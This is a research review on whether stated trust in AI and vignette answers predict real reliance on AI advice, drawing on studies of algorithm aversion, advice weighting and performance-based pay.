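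Across the bins, trust and switch rate correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 in the three settings, two with laypeople answering science questions and one with doctors making diagnoses. The doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

These correlations are five or six times Patton's average, but the two aren't directly comparable, because each data point here is an average over a bin of cases, and there are at most eleven bins. Averaging removes most of the unpredictability of individual decisions, so these correlations show how closely the bin averages follow a straight line but indicate little about how steep the line is.

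Suppose the chance of switching is 20 percent at a trust rating of 0 and rises by five points with each step, reaching 70 percent at a rating of 10. If the cases are spread evenly over the ratings and there are enough of them, the correlation across bins is 1. Across individual decisions, it is the slope times the standard deviation of trust, divided by the standard deviation of the yes-or-no outcome:

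$$r = \frac{0.05 \times 3.16}{0.497} \approx 0.32$$

If the chance of switching rose only from 40 to 50 percent, the correlation across bins would still be 1, but the correlation across decisions would be 0.06. A correlation of 0.95 across bins could therefore occur whether trust mattered a lot or very little. The doctors' acceptance rates are better evidence that it mattered, because they show the size of the difference. But they come from only 20 doctors, and a few very trusting ones could have supplied many of the high-trust cases.

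Pooling also mixes two relationships. The between-person relationship is whether people who trust the system more on average also rely on it more on average. The within-person relationship is whether someone relies on it more when their trust is above their own usual level. The two can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example of two clerks.

| | Trust before the case | Switch rate |
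|---|---|---|
| Ana, when her trust is low for her | 3 | 50% |
| Ana, when her trust is high for her | 5 | 70% |
| Ben, when his trust is low for him | 7 | 30% |
| Ben, when his trust is high for him | 9 | 50% |

Both clerks switch 20 percentage points more often when their own trust rises by two points. But Ben trusts the system far more than Ana does and switches less, averaging 40 percent to her 60. Perhaps Ben is also more confident in his own work.

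The correlation over all individual decisions combines both relationships:

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \eta_T\,\eta_R\,r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-\eta_T^2)(1-\eta_R^2)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

Here *η²* is the share of a variable's variation that lies between people, for trust (*T*) and for reliance (*R*). If that share is one half for both, a between-person correlation of 0.15 and a within-person correlation of 0.40 give a pooled correlation of 0.275. A strong pooled correlation can therefore occur even when the between-person correlation is weak. Researchers would have to compare each rating with that person's own average to isolate the within-person relationship. Srinivasan and Thomason point out the related problem that people with generally low trust contribute more of the low-trust cases. Averaging within each person first would avoid this, but they found that these averages varied widely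 because some people contributed few relevant cases.

A driving study gives cleaner evidence about whether a person's reliance changes with their trust. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulator with an automated car and asked them eight times per drive how much they trusted it. In the riskier drive, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly, and drivers believed that half their pay depended on their performance. They reported less trust, took over the wheel more often and watched the road more than in the sunny drive. The sunny drive always came first, so the order could explain some of the change.

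In a third drive, the car swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time. Trust fell at once and recovered gradually, while monitoring rose as the failure began and dropped as soon as it ended. For a while after the failure, drivers reported less trust than before but were no longer watching more closely, so even one person's trust rating can fail to match their behavior.

Trust ratings taken during use can still be useful. Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI add an explanation in favor of its answer only when a participant's trust had fallen to 4 or below. In those low-trust cases, participants rejected the AI's correct advice 13 to 31 percent less often than participants who never saw explanations. A survey taken before deployment couldn't be used this way, because it can't measure how trust changes after particular successes and failures. But asking people about their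 trust before every case may itself change how they rely on the AI.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

Self-confidence is probably the best-studied reason why people who report equal trust may rely on automation differently. In the 1990s, experiments by Lee and Moray and by Riley suggested that people decide whether to use automation by weighing their trust in it against their confidence in doing the task by hand. Two people may both rate their trust at 7 out of 10, but if one rates their own ability at 9 and the other at 4, only the second has much reason to hand over the task. Patton's experiments, in simulated warehouse management and in detecting hostile ships, support this account because people used the automation more the further their trust exceeded their self-confidence.

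A vignette study that asks only about trust therefore leaves out self-confidence, the other half of the comparison. A question about self-confidence would be easy to add, but readers of a vignette may not know how well they would do at the task. Riley found that self-confidence affected people's use of automation even though it was a poor guide to their competence.

Workload can change reliance without changing trust. Someone with too many tasks may accept an aid's answers because they can't check them. In one experiment that Patton reviewed, people under heavier workload reported less trust but also monitored the automation less. The evidence is inconsistent, though. In another study, workload affected neither trust nor reliance. In yet another, people under higher workload trusted the system more and acted on its alarms more, but were less likely to accept its silence as a sign that nothing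 was wrong. Patton's third experiment found that how hard people felt they were working influenced their use of automation.

People have more reason to want help on harder problems, but the system also makes more mistakes on them, and people notice. Students in a study by Pharmer and colleagues followed the ship aid 81 percent of the time on easy problems, 73 percent on medium ones and 64 percent on hard ones, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The aid was never wrong on the easy problems and wrong on about two in five of the hard ones, which may have taught the students to doubt it there. Someone reading a vignette about a difficult task doesn't see these mistakes, so we shouldn't expect their answer to reflect this effect.

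Designers who choose the version of a product that users trust more can also end up with the one users rely on less. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), gig drivers did their normal work with one of four designs of an AI aid that estimated their earnings. Daily surveys measured trust and reliance. The design that drivers trusted least, with an average rating of 2.77, had a reliance score of 0.59. The basic design had a higher trust rating, 3.16, but a reliance score of only 0.32.

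*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), a chatbot experiment, found a similar reversal between people. Its 407 British participants read that experts recommended a budget for a fictional city's flood defenses. Participants decided whether to approve it, chatted with an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risk, and decided again. The experiment varied whether the assistant was warm, with praise and emojis, and whether it tailored its explanations to the participant's job or hobbies.

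Of those who had first approved the budget, 54 to 60 percent now rejected it, depending on the condition. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed trust or how often people switched. Participants with more trust in the assistant's competence were more likely to follow it (a standardized effect of 0.21, holding their other measured characteristics constant). Emotional trust, which concerns feelings toward the assistant, had no significant effect on their decisions. People who gave their own knowledge of AI higher ratings trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more, so anyone predicting from a trust survey alone would have wrongly expected them to defer to it less.

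Yazan and colleagues asked about trust only after the final decision, so they can't show that trust caused it. The decision was also hypothetical, so participants had nothing at stake. The self-ratings of AI knowledge may also be poor measures of actual knowledge. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that compared such self-ratings with test scores and found a correlation of only about 0.06. People who call themselves knowledgeable about AI may mainly be comfortable with it. That is different from confidence in their own judgment, which makes people rely on a system less.

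Finally, people may be reporting different kinds of trust. Researchers distinguish between a general disposition to trust technology, trust in a particular situation, and trust learned by using a particular system. Srinivasan and Thomason measured learned trust one case before the decision it was meant to predict. They note that in earlier studies, people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. People who read a vignette about a system they have never used can report their general disposition and their reaction to the description, but not learned trust. The strongest evidence that trust predicts reliance therefore concerns a kind of trust that vignettes don't measure.

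### What trust questionnaires measure

The most widely used trust questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian and colleagues developed for automation over 20 years ago. Seven of its items express trust and five express distrust. They treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, and many researchers reverse-score the distrust items and average all twelve.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate the systems on 12 items. The ratings didn't fit a single dimension, but a model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) also found two constructs where researchers often assume one.

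An average over all items can thus hide a difference that matters for reliance. On a seven-point scale, someone who picks the midpoint for every item scores 4. Someone who averages 5 on the trust items and 5.4 on the distrust items also scores 4, because the distrust items are reverse-scored. The first person may have no opinion, while the second may expect the system to be both useful and dangerous, and might use it often while checking it closely. Scharowski and colleagues recommend measuring trust and distrust separately.

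They also object that more than half of publications alter the wording of the questionnaires they use, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and that researchers seldom check whether the altered version still measures the same thing. Other researchers write their own questions for a single study. If studies measure different attitudes under the name of trust, an average of their correlations with behavior will be hard to interpret. Such differences in measurement may also explain some of the variation in the correlations in Patton's review.

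*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested a three-item version of the scale in two studies. The short version predicted people's intentions to rely on AI recommendations about as well as the full version did. It is useful for measuring trust repeatedly without annoying users, and it fits easily into a vignette study.

But an intention to rely is also a questionnaire answer. When the same person rates their trust and then their willingness to follow a system, the two answers may agree partly because people try to be consistent, or because some people choose high numbers on every scale. To check the scale against behavior, researchers would need to record what the same people do when the system disagrees with them, ideally some time after they answer the three questions.

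## Do people treat AI advice differently when they use it than when they imagine it?

People often say they prefer a human adviser to an algorithm. But when they receive advice and then give their own answer, they often give the algorithm's advice at least as much weight as a human's. This may be because people dislike algorithms mainly in imagined situations, but studies of stated preferences and studies of advice-taking also differ in who the human adviser is, how much control people give up, and whether people have seen the algorithm make mistakes.

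### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants in their first study predicted how well real MBA students had done, using data such as test scores and interview ratings. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and learned how far off they were, some watched a statistical model make forecasts, some saw both their own results and the model's, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. Later studies had participants rank American states by number of airline passengers, or choose between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant.

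The model was more accurate than people in every study, and 83 percent of those who saw both perform saw the model do better. Even so, people who had seen both were less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it perform. The published chi-square statistics, which test whether choices differed between groups, also imply roughly how large the drop was:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

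*N* is the number of people in the comparison, *p* is the share who chose the model, and *q* is the share who had seen both forecasters. The estimates below use *p* = 0.5. The drops would be slightly smaller if choices split less evenly.

| Study | Task | Human alternative | Human error compared with the model's | Estimated drop in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MBA students | The participant | 15% larger | 41 points |
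| 3a | Airline passengers | The participant | 97% larger | 13 points |
| 3b | Airline passengers | The participant | 90% larger | 16 points |
| 4 | MBA students | An earlier participant | 15% larger | 24 points |

The drop was smaller in the airline studies, where the model had a larger advantage, but those studies also recruited participants online, while the MBA studies used a university laboratory. Among people who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster, the drop remained statistically significant in every study except 3a.

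Logg and colleagues compared how much people use the same advice when it comes from an algorithm and when it comes from a person. In their photograph experiment, everyone received the same estimate of a stranger's weight, and only the label naming an algorithm or a person as its source changed. Two further experiments used the same design with less obviously mathematical tasks. In one, participants predicted a song's next chart position from its past positions. In the other, they acted as matchmakers and predicted how much someone they had read about would like a person in a photograph.

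| Task | Label on the human advice | Weight of human advice | Weight of algorithmic advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | Average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song's chart position | 275 other participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guessing a person's weight, repeated | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Appreciation here means discounting an algorithm's advice less than a person's, not deferring to it. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm's drew on 314 people. They argue that the best weights would have been about 0.5 for the person's advice and 1 for the algorithm's. Participants' actual weights were 0.24 and 0.34, so they underused the algorithm's advice more than the person's.

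Logg and colleagues also showed the matchmaking materials to 119 researchers, most of them recruited through a judgment research society's mailing list, and asked them to predict the results. The researchers had read how people usually respond to advice and could win money for accuracy. They expected the human label to increase the weight participants gave the advice by 0.14, but it reduced the weight by about 0.11. Imagining how someone else will use an algorithm differs from imagining one's own use, but here informed people imagined a situation and got the direction of the effect wrong.

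### Why the two findings are compatible

Logg and colleagues point out that researchers often cite *Algorithm Aversion* as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, which it did not find. Before seeing any forecasts, its participants either preferred the model or had no clear preference. Participants in Logg's experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake, so they correspond to the groups in *Algorithm Aversion* that showed no aversion.

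Another difference is that Dietvorst and colleagues usually compared the algorithm with the participant's own judgment, while Logg and colleagues compared it with another adviser. To measure the effect, Logg and colleagues reran the control condition of the airline task and added a version where the alternative was another participant's estimate. Eighty-eight percent chose the algorithm over the other participant's estimate, but only 66 percent chose it over their own.

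The two groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, with average ratings of 3.80 and 3.72, but their choices differed by 22 percentage points. This is probably because people were more confident in themselves than in a fellow participant. A survey that measured only trust in the algorithm would have missed the difference in their choices.

Making people choose one source outright also exaggerates differences that are small when people can revise their estimates. Suppose someone thinks the truth lies a fraction *w* of the way from their own estimate to the algorithm's. If they can revise freely, they will move that fraction of the way. If they must pick one estimate, they should pick the one closer to what they think is the truth, which is the algorithm's only if *w* is above 0.5.

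In the first photograph experiment, participants gave an average weight of 0.45 to the algorithm's advice and 0.30 to other people's. Someone with these weights values the algorithm's advice more than other people's, but would still bet on their own estimate over the algorithm's. A researcher would therefore report algorithm appreciation after comparing the weights, but aversion after asking the person to choose between their own estimate and the algorithm's.

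The forced choice also turns a small loss of confidence into a large change in behavior. If seeing errors lowers *w* from 0.55 to 0.45, the person's weight of advice falls by only 0.10, but their choice switches. This fits the first MBA study. People who had seen both forecasters perform rated their confidence in the model about half a point lower on a five-point scale than people who had not seen the model perform, while the share choosing the model was about 41 percentage points lower.

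Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human, especially after seeing the model perform. Their confidence ratings alone would not have predicted this choice.

Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz criticize the usual forced-choice procedure because it asks people to abandon their own forecast for the algorithm's. They instead gave participants human and algorithmic information at the same time and let them form a judgment from both.

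### Does a stated preference carry over into use?

In a 2024 working paper, Logg and Rachel Schlund proposed a broader explanation, that aversion to algorithms appears when people answer hypothetical questions and fades when they make real judgments. Sunstein and Gaffe describe the evidence as "emerging" and report that people used algorithmic advice more consistently in actual judgments across a variety of scenarios, but they don't give the size of the difference.

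The two earlier papers can't settle whether this is right. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in real forecasts that affected participants' pay, and the 2019 experiments by Logg and colleagues had no condition in which people only imagined receiving advice. Bambauer and Risch's survey also showed that hypothetical questions do not always produce aversion.

A more direct test is to ask people which source they prefer and then see what they do with its advice. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) did this in two studies of forecasts about world events. Participants preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they preferred a hybrid to either alone, whatever the subject. But these preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. Whether people revised their forecasts depended mainly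 on how far the advice was from their own view and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

Vignettes rarely supply either of these facts, so readers have little to go on except the label "human" or "algorithm". That label may matter much more in the survey than it would if readers had a forecast and specific advice to compare with it.

*Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022), the preregistered plan for a further experiment, summarizes three earlier studies with the same pattern. Participants who received advice by default revised their forecasts only about half the time, whether it came from a human expert, an algorithm or a hybrid, although the advice would have improved their accuracy on average. These studies probably overlap with the two published ones, so they are not independent evidence.

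In those studies, people might have ignored their own preferences because someone else had chosen the adviser. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two experiments that removed this problem. Participants forecasting world events asked for advice from their preferred source, then decided whether and how to revise their beliefs. They tended to choose hybrid advisers when available, as their stated preferences would suggest, but their choice of source did not affect how they revised their beliefs.

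Having hybrid advice available did not make the forecasts more accurate either, although Himmelstein had predicted in the study plan that it would. When asking for advice had a cost, people asked more selectively and gained more accuracy when they asked. The stated preference thus predicted which adviser people chose, but not their use of the advice.

Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, examined whether format could also explain contradictory findings about feedback. In cue-based tasks, where people forecast from a list of characteristics, earlier studies found that people preferred algorithmic forecasts until they learned how the forecasts had turned out, and then preferred human ones. In time-series tasks, where people forecast the next value from past values, the pattern was reversed. But the formats also differed,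 because the cue-based studies asked people to choose between forecasts, while the time-series studies let them take advice.

Harvey and De Baets used the choice format for a time-series task, and the contradiction disappeared. This suggests that the format, rather than the kind of forecasting, caused the reversal. But the evidence on advice-taking came from earlier studies, so the comparison is weaker than one that randomly assigned people to the two formats.

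Their result also limits what Dietvorst's finding can predict. After learning how an algorithm's forecasts turned out, people may abandon it if they must choose between it and a human, but they may not if they can use its advice as one input. A vignette in which people read about an algorithm's past mistakes and say whether they would still choose it resembles the first situation, while many decision aids at work resemble the second.

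### Rival explanations

Studies where people choose between advisers usually differ in several ways from studies where people take advice, so different results do not show that imagining the advice caused the difference.

#### Who the human is

In the experiments by Logg and colleagues described above, the human advisers were ordinary participants, but a reader who imagines a medical or financial decision will probably picture a professional. Sunstein and Gaffe report that people are more likely to show aversion to algorithms when researchers describe the human as an expert, and more likely to show appreciation when the human is a randomly chosen decision-maker. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes earlier work that similarly attributes the inconsistent findings to framing, which changes how competent the human and the algorithm seem and therefore how people behave.

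Logg and colleagues found that people gave the algorithm more weight, while Himmelstein found no difference, perhaps because the human adviser in Himmelstein's studies was an expert. This explanation also fits a 2009 experiment by Önkal and colleagues, which compared advice from human experts and statistical methods. Dietvorst and colleagues cite it as showing that people gave the human advice more weight. Its participants adjusted forecasts after receiving advice, so taking advice does not by itself remove aversion to algorithms.

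*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes aversion based on beliefs about ability from aversion based on disliking the choice of an algorithm. If people prefer a human only because they assume the human is more skilled, equal information about skill should remove the preference. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) points out that some studies give unequal information that favors the human, or no detailed information at all.

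Their own three experiments, with 841 participants in total, presented human and algorithmic decision-makers side by side and varied how much benefit and control each offered. The results gave little evidence that people reject algorithms by default.

People may still prefer a human to an algorithm when they have equal information about both. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* found a small preference for the human even though both were equally accurate on average. That preference was much smaller than the majorities for humans in the six-country survey, whose baseline version described neither side. The two studies used different scenarios and samples, so the comparison is only suggestive.

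In Harvey and De Baets's second experiment, guidance showing how accurate the human and algorithmic forecasts were could eliminate the effect of feedback. This suggests that people infer too much from a few visible errors when they have no summary of performance.

#### The task

People may distrust algorithms for some tasks but not others. Sunstein and Gaffe describe a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues in which participants strongly preferred human advice for recommending romantic partners, writing news articles and composing songs, but preferred algorithms for driving directions, data analysis and weather forecasts. The more subjective people thought a task was, the more averse they were to using an algorithm for it.

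In the matchmaking experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to people's advice, which is the opposite of what we would expect if this aversion carried over into use. But matchmaking and recommending a partner are different tasks, and the human advice came from strangers with no special skill.

Himmelstein and Budescu provide a cleaner test because they measured both which advice people preferred and how they used it in the same subject areas. Preferences reversed between politics and economics, but the persuasiveness of the advice did not change to match. For forecasting, at least, the kind of task seems to affect what people say about advisers more than what they do with the advice. What they say may also depend on how skilled the advisers seem. According to Sunstein and Gaffe, a 2021 study by Hou and Jung found differences between tasks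 only when the human and the algorithm seemed about equally expert.

#### Seeing both options at once

Vignettes often show a human adviser and an algorithm together, while people taking advice usually see one source. Comparing options side by side can change preferences because it makes some attributes easier to judge.

Logg and colleagues let one group choose between an algorithm and another participant as their adviser before receiving advice on a photograph, and 39 of the 52 people chose the algorithm. Seeing the options together therefore does not produce aversion to algorithms by itself, at least when the human adviser is another participant. The group was not offered a choice between an algorithm and an expert, which is the comparison a vignette is more likely to evoke.

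#### Giving up control

In many vignettes, participants choose whether a human or an algorithm should make a decision. Choosing the algorithm means giving up control, while people who only receive its advice can still ignore it. A preference for a human decision-maker may therefore reflect reluctance to hand over the decision more than reluctance to listen to an algorithm.

*Knowing About Knowing* reports that Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people could overcome their aversion to algorithms if they could modify the output. According to the title of the Dietvorst paper, even slight modifications were enough. In experiments by Schaap and colleagues, control and benefits both affected whether people accepted the algorithm, and how much each mattered differed between financial and romantic decisions.

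A vignette could reproduce this feature by describing an adviser whose recommendations the reader may override. That would probably bring some answers closer to what people do in actual use, but it would not make them accurate. Himmelstein and Budescu asked about advisers rather than decision-makers, and people's stated preferences still did not predict how persuasive the advice was.

The evidence therefore best supports one part of the format explanation, that choosing a source and using its advice are different behaviors. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that the same person dislikes an algorithm when imagining it but accepts it when using it. To test that claim, researchers would have to randomly assign people to imagine or receive the same advice on the same task, with the same information about both sources and the same freedom to ignore them.

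### When people choose whether to open the tool

Laboratory participants usually see the advice whether they want it or not. Outside the laboratory, people can often choose not to open the tool, so their preferences may determine whether they see any advice at all. Himmelstein reports that people chose hybrid advice more often than human or machine advice, even when viewing it reduced their potential bonus. When people can choose whether to see advice, asking which source they would consult may predict reasonably well which one they will consult.

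The people who choose to use a tool may not be the ones it would influence most. *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* uses data from a randomized trial of algorithmic advice on choosing prescription drug insurance. The advice changed consumers' choices, apparently by changing both their beliefs about the plans and how they valued the plans' features. But the consumers predicted to respond most were less likely to seek the advice.

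Whether people open a tool can have a large effect on overall reliance. In an invented example, 100 employees each face the same number of cases in which a tool's answer differs from their own. Forty open the tool and switch to its answer in 30 percent of these cases. The other 60 never open it, but would switch in 50 percent of cases if they saw its answer.

$$\text{switch rate with optional use} = 0.40 \times 0.30 = 12\%$$

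$$\text{switch rate with advice always shown} = 0.40 \times 0.30 + 0.60 \times 0.50 = 42\%$$

A survey that correctly predicted that 40 percent of employees would open the tool would still fail to predict either figure. An advice-taking experiment that showed everyone the advice would measure the 42 percent but greatly overestimate reliance on an optional tool. Forecasting optional use requires knowing who will open the tool and how those people respond to its advice. If the employer later displays the answer automatically, employees who would not have opened the tool will also be exposed to its mistakes, and those who avoided it may follow its advice the most.

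## Does paying people for good decisions change how much they rely on AI?

Paying people for accuracy changes how much they rely on AI advice, usually modestly and not always in the same direction. In recent experiments, it raised reliance on good advice and lowered reliance on bad advice, but many people still rejected good advice or accepted bad advice. Vignette studies rarely offer such payments. In *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, Alekseev and Strobel (2026) group vignette studies with experiments in which AI is only a label and participants' choices have no consequences.

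### What economists know about payment

Economists have studied hypothetical bias mainly by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 such experiments and found that people overstated their valuations about threefold on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a mean ratio of 2.6 across 28 studies but a median of only 1.35, so a few extreme results pull the mean up considerably.

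Correcting surveys about AI with these ratios would be a mistake. People tend to overstate how much they would pay because they can be generous in a survey without spending anything. Someone answering a question about AI could exaggerate either their independence or their openness to technology, so the bias has no obvious direction.

Payment does not always improve decisions. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied payment. The most common result was no change in average performance. Payment helped mainly in tasks where people do better by trying harder, and it reduced behavior that makes people look good, such as generosity. Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated study in which higher pay alone had eliminated violations of rational choice.

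Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) later tested much larger sums in *Cognitive Biases*, offering students in Nairobi more than a month's income for good answers to problems that people often get wrong. The students took about 40 percent longer, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

Payment raises effort more reliably than it removes bias. People who get AI advice can spend the extra effort on their own judgment or on using the advice, and we can't predict which they will choose from economic theory alone.

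### The same advice with and without money

According to Greiner and colleagues, two older studies, Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990), found that financial incentives undermined the benefits of a helpful algorithm, apparently because people put more effort into their own judgment instead of relying on the algorithm.

*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Almost 1,500 participants estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Some received a fixed payment, some earned more for better estimates, and some competed in a tournament. Most received an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The algorithm's estimates were so much better than the participants' that they would have done best by adopting them almost completely.

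Greiner and colleagues report that both kinds of performance-based pay made participants spend more time and rely more on the algorithm. Individual performance pay raised the weight of advice by 0.14 for the first apartment and by 0.09 for later ones. The effect for the first apartment is about as large as the effect of labeling advice as algorithmic in Logg and colleagues' experiments. However, performance pay did not reliably reduce the errors in participants' final estimates.

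The experiment also shows that a questionnaire can miss an effect of pay. Participants with performance pay reported using the algorithm more than those with fixed pay, but their ratings of its credibility were not detectably higher.

The type of payment also changed how much a description of the algorithm mattered. Some participants read that the algorithm also drew on human expertise. With fixed pay, this raised the weight of advice by 0.09 for the first apartment and by about 0.05 later. With performance pay, it had almost no effect. Only the difference for the first apartment was statistically significant, so the evidence is limited. If the result holds up, the effects of descriptions in vignette studies that don't pay for accuracy may shrink or disappear when accuracy matters.

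Greiner's participants had good advice but used too little of it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied the reverse case. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and chose an AI model that almost always answered incorrectly. Participants could always decline to answer.

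Three of the experiments, with 2,508 participants, compared people with and without money at stake. Those with stakes gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know". In the first, participants who could ask the AI for advice did so on average for 5.44 of the six questions without stakes and 4.93 with them. In another, which reminded participants of the stakes before every question, the averages were 5.27 and 4.53. The stakes therefore reduced requests by only about 9 and 14 percent.

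In the first of these experiments, stakes raised accuracy with the AI from 10 to 17 percent, but participants with stakes and no AI got 33 percent right. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, stakes raised accuracy from 7 to 14 percent, still about half the 27 percent that people got right without AI.

The money did not help more because participants overestimated their accuracy, and the bonus gave them little information with which to correct that. With equal gains and losses, answering pays off on average only if one is more likely than not to be right. In the first experiment, participants with stakes and access to AI answered 98 percent of the questions and got 17 percent right, losing about 6 cents per question on average. Saying "I don't know" would have cost nothing, but they rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so by their own estimate answering was the profitable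 choice.

Feedback can supply some of that information. Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 450 people reasoning puzzles that often tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI chat, which the researchers had set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. One group earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other group got neither incentives nor feedback.

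When participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 20.0 percent of the time in the control group and 42.3 percent with incentives and feedback. When it was right, they followed it 87.6 percent of the time in the control group and 92.2 percent with incentives and feedback. Incentives and feedback together thus helped people distinguish good advice from bad. Wharton Executive Education (2026) accurately describes participants who received both as "far more likely" to override incorrect advice, but they still accepted most of it.

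Shaw and Nave always combined incentives with feedback, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Much of the effect may have come from feedback, because the students in Nairobi improved little when Enke and colleagues offered them far more money in a study that included similar puzzles.

Incentives and feedback also made people try harder, and their accuracy on a puzzle without AI rose from 42.4 to 64.2 percent. On puzzles where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose less, from 30.7 to 45.5 percent. Wrong AI advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points in the group with incentives and feedback, compared with about 12 in the control group.

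### Stakes that exist only in the description

Some researchers vary how serious a decision is by changing the story around it. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business and choose whether an algorithm or a human expert would provide its service. A failure could be grave in three scenarios (driving passengers, evaluating MRI scans, assessing criminal case files) and was fairly trivial in the other three (matching people for dates, choosing recipes, forecasting the weather).

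The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70 percent of the time and the expert 60 percent. They received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded. To determine whether it did, they drew a card from a pack of ten, which had seven winning cards for the algorithm and six for the expert.

The algorithm was always the better option, but 39 percent of students chose the expert. In the trivial scenarios 70.8 percent chose the algorithm, compared with 50.7 percent in the grave ones. Each extra point of perceived gravity, on a 0-to-10 scale, lowered the probability of choosing the algorithm by about four percentage points. Filiz and colleagues call this a tragedy because people avoid the better option when failure would do the most harm.

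Students in this experiment could earn real money, but their choices put no patient's life at risk. A student choosing who should read MRI scans had the same €4 at stake as a student choosing recipes. The expected payment was €2.80 with the algorithm and €2.40 with the expert, so choosing the expert cost 40 cents on average. Many students may have been willing to pay that to avoid feeling that they had left a patient to a machine. The experiment did not test whether a hospital manager would accept ten more failures per hundred scans for the same reason.

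Filiz and colleagues expect that doubling the reward to €8 would make little difference, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that the scenarios differ in more than the seriousness of their consequences. For example, students may not have believed that a self-driving car outperforms a driver, despite the instructions. Each scenario had only 22 to 25 students, so the results for individual scenarios are imprecise. Other vignette evidence is mixed. Filiz and colleagues cite a study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova in which the seriousness of the consequences made no difference.

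Described stakes and real stakes can therefore push people in opposite directions. Students were less willing to choose an algorithm when the scenario was more serious, while Greiner's participants relied on one more when they were paid for performance. The experiments differ in many ways, including whether people handed over the decision or only took advice, so this comparison is not a direct test. It is still a reason to doubt that describing serious consequences affects people the way real ones do.

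People may stop preferring humans to algorithms when they care mainly about money. Antoniou reports that Germann and Merkle ran the first incentivized experiment on algorithm aversion in economics and found no aversion. Their participants chose between human and algorithmic financial intermediaries and cared mainly about returns.

### When copying the AI is the best policy

Paying participants for correct answers gives them a reason to be accurate, but it can also give them a reason to copy the AI without thinking through each case. Suppose a study pays 10 cents for each correct answer on 30 cases. A participant would get 60 percent right alone, and the AI gets 70 percent right. On average, the participant would earn $1.80 by answering alone and $2.10 by copying the AI every time.

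A participant who knows which of their own answers to trust can do better than by always copying the AI. Suppose they feel sure about half the cases and get 80 percent of those right, but only 40 percent of the others, while the AI gets 70 percent right in both halves. Keeping their own answer when sure and copying the AI otherwise raises their accuracy to 75 percent and their earnings to $2.25. But to find out which cases they are sure about, they must work through all 30, for only 15 cents more than they would earn by copying every answer. To someone who values their time at $12 an hour, 15 cents is worth 45 seconds of work, or 1.5 seconds per case, so copying everything is the sensible policy.

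The researcher would record 100 percent over-reliance because this participant accepted every wrong answer. The participant may have no particular opinion of the AI, though the result could easily be mistaken for blind trust.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a general formula, building on work by Bansal and colleagues. Let *γ* be the reward for a correct answer, *β* the penalty for a wrong one, and *λ* the cost of the effort of solving a case oneself. A person who knows the chance that the AI is right (*P*<sub>AI</sub>) and their own chance of being right (*P*<sub>H</sub>), and cares only about pay and effort, will accept the AI's answer when

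$$P_{\text{AI}} \geq P_{\text{H}} - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

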